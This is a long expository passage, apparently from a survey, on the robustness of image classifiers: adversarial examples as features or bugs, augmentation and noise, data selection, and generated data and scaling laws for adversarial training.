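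Recent work confirms that networks depend on particular frequencies, which can be low as well as high. In two studies, reducing the dependence on one range of frequencies increased the dependence on another. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found shortcuts in the low frequencies, which fog changes heavily. Removing these frequencies improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%, but reduced it under alterations that damaged the high frequencies the network had started to rely on. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), training that began with low-frequency pictures and added fine detail later made networks more robust to changes such as fog and contrast, but more sensitive to high-frequency changes such as pixel noise.

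### Learning from adversarial examples with the wrong labels

Fourier filtering tests patterns that the experimenter chooses in advance. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, instead used an adversarial attack to find the patterns. They asked whether adversarial examples exploit flaws in one trained network or patterns that help classify new pictures.

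They define a *feature* as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y=\pm1$ and permitted changes $\delta\in\Delta$, its usefulness without and with an adversary is

$$\mathbb E\big[y\,f(x)\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly positive on unaltered inputs but negative when an adversary can change them. Suppose one input coordinate is always $0.05$ for cats and $-0.05$ for dogs, and another is $1$ or $-1$ and indicates the correct animal 90% of the time. After scaling, their usefulness is 1 and 0.8, which can lead ordinary training to rely more on the first coordinate. If an adversary can change each original coordinate by 0.1, the values become $-1$ and 0.7, because the adversary can make the first coordinate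 indicate the wrong animal every time.

To test whether real pictures contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took a CIFAR10 picture, say of a bird, altered it very slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for the whole training set, then trained a new network on the altered pictures and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones.

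| Training set | CIFAR10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed for each old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative, although its accuracy is the lowest. With a fixed rule, every altered bird is labeled "cat", so visible shape predicts the new label perfectly. A network that had learned only shape would call every normal bird a cat and score close to zero, well below the 10% expected from guessing. The network scored 43.7%, so it learned something else that the altered birds share with real cats, and the small alteration is the only plausible source. Some of the patterns that an attack adds must therefore occur in normal pictures and help to classify them, even though people can't see them and a tiny change can reverse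 them.

When the new classes are chosen at random, a network could instead be learning from visible features of the new class, which the attack may slightly strengthen. The fixed rule excludes this explanation because the visible features of the old class outweigh those of the new class and point to the wrong answer.

Fragile but useful patterns also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered pictures with fixed new classes. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples.

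### Adversarial examples without useful patterns

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without using any such pattern. An ordinary attack changes a picture $x$ to reduce the loss of the attacked network $f$ for a wrong class $t$. Nakkiran trained ten further networks $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$ from different random starting points and minimised

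$$L(f,x,t)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $y$ is the true class. The altered picture has to fool $f$ while the ten other networks still classify it correctly. If the alteration added a pattern that is typical of class $t$, the other networks would probably respond to it too.

With changes of at most 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel, this attack fooled the original network on 98.6% of pictures but a newly trained network on only 0.8%. The ordinary attack fooled them on 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with changes limited in total length. A network trained on ordinary adversarial examples classified 33.2% of normal pictures correctly. One trained on the new kind classified only 2.8% correctly and gave the shifted label on 70.8%, for example calling birds cats. It had learned visible shape because the alterations contained no other pattern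 for it to learn.

Nakkiran also constructed data with no fragile patterns. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight random noise on every pixel and wrong labels on 10% of the pictures. A simple rule classifies them perfectly even if an adversary changes each pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $1$. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. An adversary could then change its answer on almost every test picture by changing each pixel by 0.01. A network trained for only one pass over the data was robust. As in the similar experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, fitting wrong labels made the network fragile, but only when the pixels were also noisy.

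In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results and said they had never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful patterns. They claimed that such patterns exist, so repairing flaws in the network will not be enough. They also thought the new attack supported their account, because other networks learned nothing from examples that fooled only one network. This is what one would expect if useful patterns are why adversarial examples carry over between networks.

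Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced both experiments and measured how common each type of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of the attacked network and checked how far an alteration moved the copies' average output, compared with the usual distance between normal pictures of the two classes. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255, 64.3% of successful alterations moved the copies by less than a tenth of that distance, so they mostly exploited flaws specific to the attacked network. At 8/255 the share was 0.2%. So attacks that can change each pixel more mainly use patterns that all the networks have learned.

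If fragile patterns in the data cause much of the problem, removing them from the training set should help. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding each training picture. They started from an unrelated picture and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented it in nearly the same way as the original. The rebuilt picture then contains mainly the patterns that the robust network uses. Crawford and colleagues' replication gives the following accuracies on normal CIFAR10 pictures:

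| Training set and method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, changes up to 3/255 | Robust accuracy, changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals, ordinary training | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Originals, adversarial training | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| Rebuilt with a robust network, ordinary training | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network, ordinary training | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

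Changing only the training data gave considerable robustness to small changes in the input but almost none to larger ones. Crawford and colleagues found that the network trained on the rebuilt pictures was using fragile patterns again, probably because robust patterns are made up of many fragile ones. Cleaning a dataset therefore doesn't replace adversarial training.

Researchers also disagree about how real the fragile patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on pictures containing only robust or only non-robust (fragile) features, using ordinary training and three methods that learn without labels. Under the least favourable method, robust features gave 79.1% of the accuracy achieved by training on normal CIFAR10 pictures, and non-robust features gave 30.7%. Non-robust features may therefore be closer to shortcuts of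 label-based training than to general properties of the objects.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects this explanation with the work of Ilyas and colleagues. In its experiment, a toy network had to store 100 features, 30 strong and 70 weak, in 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features, while ordinary training dropped none in some settings. But the design made this outcome likely. The strong features were multiplied by 6 and the weak ones by 0.2, so in one setting the permitted attack was about five times as large as the value of an active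 weak feature. The experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't show that real image networks work this way.

### Random noise on the pixels

Data augmentation means changing training inputs at random while keeping their labels, or in some versions mixing the labels too. If $T_r$ is a random change that keeps the label, the aim becomes

$$\min_\theta\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_r\big[L(\theta,T_r(x_i),y_i)\big].$$

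Adversarial training uses the worst permitted change, whereas augmentation averages over random ones and so teaches invariance to them.

For pixel noise, a simple case shows how this works. Suppose a model computes the score $w^\top x$, and training minimises the squared distance between score and label. If the noise $\eta$ has a mean of zero and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\mathbb E_\eta\big[(y-w^\top(x+\eta))^2\big]=(y-w^\top x)^2+w^\top\Sigma\,w.$$

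The noise adds a penalty on the weights along every direction in which it varies. Independent noise of variance $s^2$ on each pixel adds the penalty $s^2\lVert w\rVert_2^2$, which favours small weights and so a small Lipschitz constant. For deep networks, the same reasoning holds only approximately, and only for weak noise.

A network trained on one kind of noise can still fail on another. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained image networks from scratch on pictures from 16 everyday categories, so guessing gives 6.25% accuracy. Networks trained on a particular distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people did. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels pure black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse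 was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

Training on more types of distortion did not make networks robust to a type of noise they had not seen. Two networks were each trained on eight types of picture, including blurred, rotated and low-contrast ones, and did well on all eight. Each had seen only one of two types of noise, and its accuracy on the other was 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. This may be because each type of noise has its own regularity. For example, ignoring extreme pixels helps against salt-and-pepper noise but not against noise that slightly changes every pixel. The experiment did not test this explanation.

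Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, measured how an alteration such as motion blur changes the activations inside a small network, and computed the covariance of these changes. They then added random noise with the same covariance inside the network and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures of clothing. This shaped noise was strongest in the directions in which the alteration moves a picture's representation. Under strong motion blur, accuracy was 64% with shaped noise, compared with 29% with noise of the same total strength spread equally in all directions and 30% without noise. Against a medium-strength adversarial attack, accuracy was 54% with shaped noise and 26% with equally spread noise.

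This benefit carried over from one adversarial attack to another, but noise shaped by one natural alteration gave little or no protection against most others. Geirhos and colleagues had found much the same for pixel noise eight years earlier. No type of noise helped against elastic distortion, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

Despite the older result, augmentation may still help against natural alterations. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes it as one of the main approaches to such robustness and says that it consistently helps. Average performance over many alterations can improve even if performance on some of them does not, so a developer needs to see the result for each type separately.

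### Random crops, flips and colour changes

Classical augmentation changes a picture so that it resembles a different photograph of the same object. Random crops train a network to ignore the object's exact position, flips train it to ignore which way the object faces, and colour changes train it to ignore some differences in lighting. Newer methods make less natural changes. MixUp blends two pictures and their labels, CutMix pastes part of one picture into another, and CutOut blanks out a region. Manifold MixUp blends the internal representations of two pictures. A developer can also add pictures from an image generator.

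Several studies had credited these newer methods with better adversarial robustness. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, noticed that those studies had always combined the methods with classical augmentation and had usually changed a fixed share of the training pictures. They tested each method alone and in combination, and varied the probability of augmentation from 10% to 100%. They trained every network three times and attacked it with small changes to the input pictures. The table shows the overall trends on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 compared with no augmentation. Generated pictures were available only for CIFAR10.

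| Method | Standard accuracy, method alone | Robust accuracy, method alone | Robust accuracy, with classical augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical (flips, rotations, colour changes) | much higher | much higher | – |
| MixUp | slightly lower | much lower | slightly higher |
| Manifold MixUp | much higher | much lower | slightly higher |
| CutMix | much higher | much lower | slightly higher |
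| CutOut | slightly higher | slightly lower | much higher |
| Generated pictures | much lower | about the same | slightly higher |

None of the newer methods clearly improved robustness on its own. In combination, most of them improved it less than classical augmentation alone, so classical augmentation probably accounts for the benefit that earlier studies reported. Manifold MixUp and CutMix are especially likely to mislead developers, because they raise standard accuracy while making the network easier to attack.

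When Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues used MixUp, Manifold MixUp or CutMix alone, robustness fell as they increased the probability of augmenting a training image. The probability had less effect when they combined these methods with classical augmentation, and hardly any effect for CutOut. Comparing methods at a single probability can therefore give a misleading ranking.

To look for a cause, they measured how often a network's answer changes at random points a fixed distance $\epsilon$ from a test picture:

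$$\hat r=\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^s\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i)\neq f(z_{ij})\big],\qquad \lVert z_{ij}-x_i\rVert=\epsilon.$$

Networks with a higher value, and so a rougher boundary between classes, were easier to attack. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also compared augmented pictures with the robust and non-robust training sets that Ilyas and colleagues built. Pictures from MixUp and CutMix most often had a nearest neighbour from the non-robust set, and classically augmented pictures least often had one. Both results are correlations, but they suggest that unnatural mixtures can lead a network to learn fragile patterns.

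The attacks in this comparison changed each pixel by at most 1/255, or the whole picture by a vector of length at most 0.1. Crawford and colleagues' ordinary network was 66.5% accurate against changes of 1/255 and 0.7% accurate against changes of 8/255, so a gain under the weaker attack may disappear under a stronger one.

Crawford and colleagues' results also suggest which weaknesses classical augmentation can address. They made adversarial examples for a network trained with random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, then applied the same kinds of random change to the examples. Ordinary adversarial examples still produced the attacker's chosen answer 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for examples made by Nakkiran's method. The network returned to the correct answer for 85.7% of the latter. Random changes thus disrupt attacks on the flaws of a single network, but hardly affect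 attacks on fragile patterns that survive a crop or a flip. An attacker who expects the random changes can also apply them while searching for adversarial examples.

### Fractals and randomised simulation

Randomness can also come from a computer program instead of a camera. Procedural images are pictures that a program draws from a mathematical rule, such as fractals, whose shapes repeat at different scales. A developer can blend a random fractal into each training photograph and keep the photograph's label. The fractal brings edges and textures at many scales, so the network has to recognise the object despite structured clutter that pixel noise lacks. MixUp adds clutter too, but it comes from another labelled object and changes the label. A fractal belongs to no class, which leaves the label clear as long as the object remains visible. (Other developers fine-tune networks on procedural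 images directly, for example on geometric masks.)

Roboticists use a related method called domain randomisation. A neural network that processes a robot's camera images can train on simulated scenes, where labels are free and exact, but simulated pictures never look quite like real ones. The simulator therefore gives every scene different colours, textures, lighting and camera positions. The network can't rely on any of these as a shortcut, so it has to use what stays constant, such as the shape of the objects. If the variation is wide enough, the network may process a real kitchen as it would another random scene. When the network is trained to control movement, the simulator can also vary weight, friction and motor delays.

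Randomizing a simulator helps only with the properties that it varies. If every simulated object is rigid, randomly varying the friction won't prepare a robot for a soft bag. Similarly, training on blurred and rotated pictures did not prepare Geirhos and colleagues' networks for an unfamiliar type of noise.

### When randomness helps

Random variation helps when it changes what is irrelevant to the label and leaves what is relevant intact. The noise formula above makes this precise in a small example. Suppose a spam filter has two inputs. The first, $x_1$, is $1$ if a message asks for card details and $-1$ if not, and $x_2$ does the same for the word "free". In the training data both match the label exactly. A linear filter with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and noise variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ then minimises

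$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2+s_1^2w_1^2+s_2^2w_2^2.$$

Later, honest shops start to write "free" and scammers stop, so $x_2$ reverses. The score in favour of the correct answer becomes $w_1-w_2$.

| Noise added in training (variance 1) | $w_1$ (card details) | $w_2$ ("free") | Score after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, starting from zero weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| On both inputs | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
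| Only on "free" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only on card details | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Equal noise on both inputs makes the filter less confident without changing which input it relies on more. Noise on the shortcut alone removes the problem. Noise on the relevant input alone makes the filter rely entirely on the shortcut, so it misclassifies every message after the reversal. All four filters classify the unaltered training data perfectly, so standard accuracy would not reveal the difference.

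The image experiments broadly fit this account. Preble and colleagues found that noise was more effective when it varied the images in ways that the network should ignore. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that flips, rotations and colour changes improved robustness, while mixing pictures together reduced it when used alone. However, which changes the network should ignore depends on the task. Flipping a picture of a cat is harmless, but flipping a "b" can turn it into a "d". Similarly, a colour change that helps a classifier recognise cars would harm one that identifies ripe fruit.

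A developer of a spam filter could randomly vary the shop names, amounts, greetings and spelling in her training messages while keeping the request and the link unchanged. If her program sometimes deleted the link from a scam, the remaining text might be a legitimate message labeled "spam". This would add label noise, which a large filter would fit if trained for long enough.

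## Experiments that weigh the number of examples against their kind

Real datasets are rarely sorted into a grid of known attributes. A developer who can't train on everything must choose which examples to keep, and one who has too few may generate synthetic ones. In both cases, the best choice depends on the number of examples and can also depend on the network being trained.

### Easy examples when data are scarce, hard ones when they are plentiful

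Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, developed a theory of selection for a linear classifier. Each input is a list of $N$ random normal numbers, and a hidden weight vector $T$ gives it the label $y=\operatorname{sign}(T\cdot x)$. The learner has to recover $T$ from $P$ labelled examples. To select among them, the developer first trains a rough "probe" classifier for a short time. With $J$ for its weights, the margin of example $i$ is

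$$m_i = J\cdot(y_i x_i).$$

An example is easy if it has a large margin, meaning it lies far from the probe's boundary on the correct side, and hard if its margin is small or negative. The developer keeps a fraction $f$ of the examples and trains a new classifier on them. According to the theory, it is better to keep the easiest examples when $P$ is small compared with $N$, and the hardest when $P$ is large.

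A simpler learner shows why easy examples help when data are scarce. Suppose it multiplies each example by its label and averages the results, as in the Gaussian model. Let $T$ have length 1. A random example then contributes 0.80 on average in the direction of $T$, compared with 1.27 for an example from the easiest half of the pool and 0.32 for one from the hardest half. All three kinds add the same amount of noise in the other directions. With $N=200$ and 50 retained examples, the error is about 38% for random examples, 32% for easy ones and 45% for hard ones.

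A learner that averages its examples would do better with easy ones, however many it had. The classifier in the theory must instead classify every retained example correctly. Once it has plenty of data, its remaining errors lie close to the boundary, where only hard examples are informative. Suppose 1,000 points are scattered between 0 and 1, and the learner has to find the value that separates two classes. Ten random points leave a gap of about 0.18 in which the boundary could lie, while the ten points closest to the boundary narrow it to about 0.002.

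In the theory, the error is inversely proportional to the number of training examples when they are chosen at random. Sorscher and colleagues showed that the error can fall exponentially with the number of retained examples if the developer keeps a smaller fraction of the original pool as it grows. If the fraction is fixed, the error eventually falls at the slower rate again. They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on parts of CIFAR10 and found the same switch from easy to hard examples.

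The theory assumes correct labels. In a real dataset, the hardest examples are likely to include mislabelled ones, so a developer who keeps only hard examples may increase the share of wrong labels.

Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, compared 11 selection methods and found that a method can do much worse than random selection. One method, EL2N, scores each example by how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer early in training. Training on the 5% of CIFAR10 with the highest scores gave 15.0% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets of the same size gave 55.5%. With half the data or more, a method that favours hard examples often came first, but the differences between methods were small.

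Selection also takes time, because every method except random choice first has to process the whole dataset. Liu and Han compared methods at eight time budgets on each of two datasets, and either a random subset or training on all the data gave the best result in all sixteen comparisons. On ImageNet, in nearly equal total time, training on all the data for fewer passes gave 66.2% accuracy, a random subset 65.8% and a carefully selected one 64.1%. A developer could make up the time spent on selection by training many networks on the same subset, if a subset that suits one network also suits the others.

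### The budget at which spread-out examples overtake easy ones

Liu, Yin and Han (2026), in *Useful to Whom?*, tested whether it does. They used ImageNet-100, a part of ImageNet with 100 classes, and reduced the photographs to 32 pixels per side. For each budget of $m$ images per class, they selected two subsets:

- For the *easy* subset, they trained a ResNet-18 for ten passes over the data, recorded how often it classified each image correctly during those passes, and kept the images with the highest scores in each class.
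- For the *spread-out* subset, they used a method called Herding. It adds images one at a time so that the average of their representations approaches the average for the whole class.

Herding gives a balanced sample of a class by matching the class's average, but the sample may miss some rare kinds of image, so it covers the class fairly weakly.

Liu and colleagues then trained new networks on both subsets and computed

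$$\text{gap}(m)=\text{accuracy(easy)}-\text{accuracy(spread-out)}.$$

The *crossover* $m_0$ is the budget at which this gap first changes from positive to negative, interpolated between the two nearest tested budgets. Easy images are more useful than spread-out ones below this budget and less useful above it.

In the main experiment they kept the selected subsets fixed and changed only the network that trained on them. One network was an ordinary ResNet-18. The other had twice as many channels in every layer, which raised the number of parameters from 11.2 million to 44.8 million. The accuracies below are averages over three runs:

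| Images per class | Ordinary network: easy | Spread-out | Random | Wide network: easy | Spread-out | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 27.1% | 23.3% | 19.2% | 26.0% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| 55 | 31.6% | 31.2% | 25.1% | 29.1% | 23.9% | 20.0% |
| 65 | 33.7% | 35.2% | 30.4% | 31.4% | 28.2% | 24.0% |
| 80 | 36.1% | 38.5% | 33.9% | 34.5% | 33.9% | 29.7% |
| 100 | 37.6% | 43.0% | 38.3% | 37.2% | 39.3% | 34.6% |

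In the row for 65 images per class, the gap is $33.7-35.2=-1.5$ points for the ordinary network and $31.4-28.2=+3.2$ points for the wide one. A developer who chose the spread-out subset because it suited the ordinary network would lose 3.2 points on the wide network, about a tenth of the 31.4 points possible with the other subset.

For the ordinary network, the gap falls from $+0.4$ at 55 images to $-1.5$ at 65, so the crossover is at $55+10\times0.4/1.9\approx57$. For the wide network, the same calculation between 80 and 100 images gives about 85. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with EL2N as the measure of easiness, using each network's own scores to select its easy images. The images selected by the two measures overlapped by only about 17%, but the crossovers were similar, at 54 and 87.

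The crossover moved because switching from the ordinary network to the wide one reduced accuracy more for the spread-out subset (3.4 to 7.3 points) than for the easy subset (at most 2.5 points). At small budgets, both subsets clearly beat random selection. But by 100 images per class, the easy subset was slightly worse than a random one on the ordinary network, so continuing to collect only typical examples can be worse than choosing examples at random.

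### Feature maps, image detail and transformers

The size of the network's feature maps mattered as well as its width. A convolutional network turns a picture into successive grids of numbers, called feature maps, in which each position describes one part of the picture. It averages the last map over all positions before the final classification. Liu and colleagues enlarged the 32-pixel pictures to 64 pixels, which doubled the side length of every feature map without adding information. They also changed the size of the maps without changing the input, by altering one layer's stride, the step by which it moves its convolution kernels across the picture.

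| Input size | Change to the network | Last feature map | Crossover, images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | None | 4 × 4 | 85 |
| 32 pixels | Smaller step in the last stage | 8 × 8 | 64 |
| 64 pixels | None | 8 × 8 | 57 |
| 64 pixels | Larger step in the first layer | 4 × 4 | 90 |

The crossover followed the size of the last map more closely than the size of the input. Liu and colleagues suggest that easy images may repeat similar information at many positions, so averaging over more positions adds less for them than for spread-out images. They did not test this explanation directly.

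Network width had less effect when the pictures were more detailed. With 64 pixels of real detail per side, the crossover stayed between 53 and 59 images per class, even though the widest network had 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest. On the full ImageNet dataset at normal resolution, the crossover ranged from 42.5 to 44.4 images per class with the first measure of easiness and from 31.7 to 38.4 with EL2N. The large shift from 57 to 85 therefore comes from an unusually sensitive setting, and developers working with detailed photographs have less reason to worry about network width.

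Changing the type of network had a greater effect. On a small Vision Transformer, which divides a picture into patches and computes how they relate to each other, the spread-out subset worked best at every budget from 25 to 250 images per class. It raised accuracy by 1 to 3 points over a random subset, while the easy images selected by ResNet-18 raised it by at most 0.9 points. The transformer fitted 99.8% of its training images at 180 images per class, so failure to learn the training set can't explain the result. But at 250 images per class, its accuracy on new pictures was only about 30%, against 49% after training on all the data. With pretraining or a different training method, it might also benefit from easy images at small budgets.

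### From standard accuracy to robustness

All these selection experiments measured standard accuracy, so any conclusion about robustness is an inference, and the earlier theorems give reasons for opposite conclusions. A robust classifier may need hard examples close to the boundary, but these are also more likely to have wrong labels. Since robustness can require more samples, the number of examples at which hard or spread-out ones become worthwhile might be higher for adversarial training, but neither Sorscher and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues measured this.

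Results for distilled datasets show that standard accuracy and accuracy under attack can diverge. A distilled dataset is a very small set of artificial images optimised to replace a large training set. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026), enlarging one for CIFAR10 from 1 to 50 images per class raised standard accuracy from 23.4% to 69.8%. Accuracy under the weakest attack rose less, from 14.8% to 43.0%. Under a stronger attack, the accuracy of one of the methods fell from 12.2% to 3.1% over the same range. Distilled images are not selected photographs, so these results don't settle how selection affects robustness. Still, it would be unwise to choose a subset by standard accuracy alone if the classifier will face an adversary.

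### When more diversity leaves too few examples

An experiment with text clearly shows the harm of spreading a small number of examples too widely. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had a language model write exam questions in 200 separate batches of five. When the model had no record of earlier batches, 34% of the questions in the last 50 batches were near-duplicates of questions in the first 50. Their method for increasing diversity discards ideas that the model rates as obvious, rejects near-duplicates and changes the prompt to ask for neglected topics.

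They then trained a classifier based on DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict a question's category. To compare the methods fairly, they used only the largest categories in each set.

| How they produced the questions | Training questions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| No measures to increase diversity | 355 | 83.8% |
| Discarding obvious ideas and near-duplicates | 147 | 43.5% |
| Full method, strict limit on similarity | 54 | 12.7% |
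| Full method, looser limit | 164 | 44.9% |

The full method with the strict limit accepted 919 questions, so rejection alone doesn't explain why only 54 were left for training. The language model gave the questions so many category labels that even the largest categories were small. The questions became more varied while the number per category fell sharply, much as spreading samples over a wider region makes them less dense.

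The fall in the score probably exaggerates the harm. Lingo and Chhajer trained every classifier for three passes in batches of 16, so the classifier trained on the 54 diverse questions had about 12 parameter updates, compared with 69 for the one trained on the 355 repetitive questions. It may have just needed more passes. They also tested each classifier on questions from its own set. Some of the 89 test questions in the repetitive set were probably close to training questions, and the diverse set had only 14 test questions.

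On ideas for sustainable packaging, the diverse set scored slightly higher with fewer examples (19.3% from 152, against 17.1% from 245). A developer who generates spam messages to train a filter should therefore count how many examples of each kind remain after removing duplicates, and generate more of any kind that has only a few.

### Generated images in adversarial training

Image generators can produce far more samples than anyone could collect. The generated pictures used in adversarial training usually come from a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures. It can create a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step. To get more CIFAR10 pictures, a developer trains a diffusion model on the 50,000 real training pictures and their labels, then asks it for a cat, for example, and labels the result "cat".

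During adversarial training, each batch contains both real and generated pictures, and the program attacks all of them before updating the classifier. If one picture in eight is real, the real pictures have a weight of one eighth in the average loss.

The generated pictures address robust overfitting. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) describes this as a problem in which robust accuracy on test pictures gets worse during training, although the training loss keeps falling and standard accuracy stays stable. The network fits attacked versions of the training pictures in ways that don't carry over to new pictures. With millions of generated pictures, the network sees each one only a few times, so it gains less from fitting individual pictures and more from learning patterns that many of them share.

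This agrees with the theorems on sample size, but a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs can't supply the same information as millions of new ones, because it has no examples of objects or scenes missing from those photographs. It probably helps by producing plausible variations between them, which gives the classifier training examples where it would otherwise have none.

### Scaling laws for robust accuracy

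Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much a larger network, more images or better images can improve robustness. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. Seven versions of the image generators produced images of different quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. The generators' FIDs ranged from 35.54 to 1.65, where zero means identical statistics.

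They then fitted formulas to the results. In one of them, the loss of a network with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ pictures is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second falls as the number of pictures grows. The last term, $E'$, is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures. Both $B'$ and $E'$ depend on the quality of the pictures. The estimate of $E'$ is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for a perfect generator. More pictures from an imperfect generator therefore can't fully make up for their lower quality.

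The quality of the generator also affects how a developer should divide computing power between a larger network and more pictures. In a separate calculation for the worst generator, the best network size grew as computing power raised to the power 0.73, and the best number of pictures as computing power raised to the power 0.27. With 100 times the computing power, the best network would therefore be about 29 times as large, but the best number of pictures would be only 3.5 times as large. With a good generator, the exponents were 0.56 and 0.43, so the same increase would call for a network about 13 times as large and 7 times as many pictures.

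Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to build better networks. They found that the previous record holder had too many parameters for the number of pictures it had trained on. With the same computing budget, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the older one with 267 million. With a larger budget and 300 million different generated pictures, their best network reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% standard accuracy. Another network trained only on generated pictures reached 71.7% robust accuracy, although the generator had needed real photographs.

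These experiments separate the effect of quantity from that of quality, but they don't distinguish quality from diversity. A generator's FID gets worse if its pictures look unrealistic, or if they are realistic but leave out much of the variety of real photographs, so the scaling laws can't show whether realism or diversity matters more. Bartoldson and colleagues also studied only one family of convolutional networks on one dataset of small pictures, so the exponents may differ for other networks and datasets.

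### Attacked images that also fool people

The scaling laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect training images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with methods available at the time would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

To find out why there should be a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network had misclassified. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also process images, tried to classify them. The team counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had added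 what looked like an object of another class.

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that no permitted change alters the correct label. If a change of 8/255 per pixel can turn a horse into something that people call a dog, the perturbation set is too large for some pictures, and a classifier that answers "dog" may be right. Removing such invalid pictures from the test raised the best network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The network still misclassified 1,902 pictures that people could recognise, so invalid pictures account for only about a quarter of its failures.

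If people could correctly classify every attacked picture that the network got right, their average accuracy on the whole test would be 90.5%, close to the limit predicted by the scaling laws. The agreement may be partly luck, because the human estimate comes from three people who worked on the project and depends on an untested assumption about 7,371 pictures they did not classify. The predicted limit is also uncertain, since it comes from extending a curve far beyond the largest network in the experiments.

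### Diffusion representations as an additional signal

A diffusion model can also contribute something other than pictures. To remove noise from a picture, it computes internal representations of what the picture contains. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to produce representations of attacked pictures that match the diffusion model's representations of the originals. They added a second term to the loss of adversarial training:

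$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{adversarial}}-\lambda\,\operatorname{sim}\big(g(h_{\text{classifier}}),h_{\text{diffusion}}\big).$$

Here $h$ is a representation, $g$ is a small trainable network that converts one kind of representation into the other, and $\operatorname{sim}$ measures how similar the directions of two representations are. The constant $\lambda$, set to 1.2, controls the weight of the new term. The diffusion model is needed only for training, so the finished classifier runs as fast as before.

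The following results are for CIFAR10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Each cell gives standard accuracy first and robust accuracy second.

| Network | Generated pictures | Adversarial training | With diffusion representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | None | 84.6% / 55.3% | 89.2% / 57.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.1% / 63.4% | 92.3% / 64.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.4% / 67.3% | 93.2% / 67.9% |
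| Vision Transformer | 50 million | 94.4% / 71.3% | 95.1% / 72.0% |

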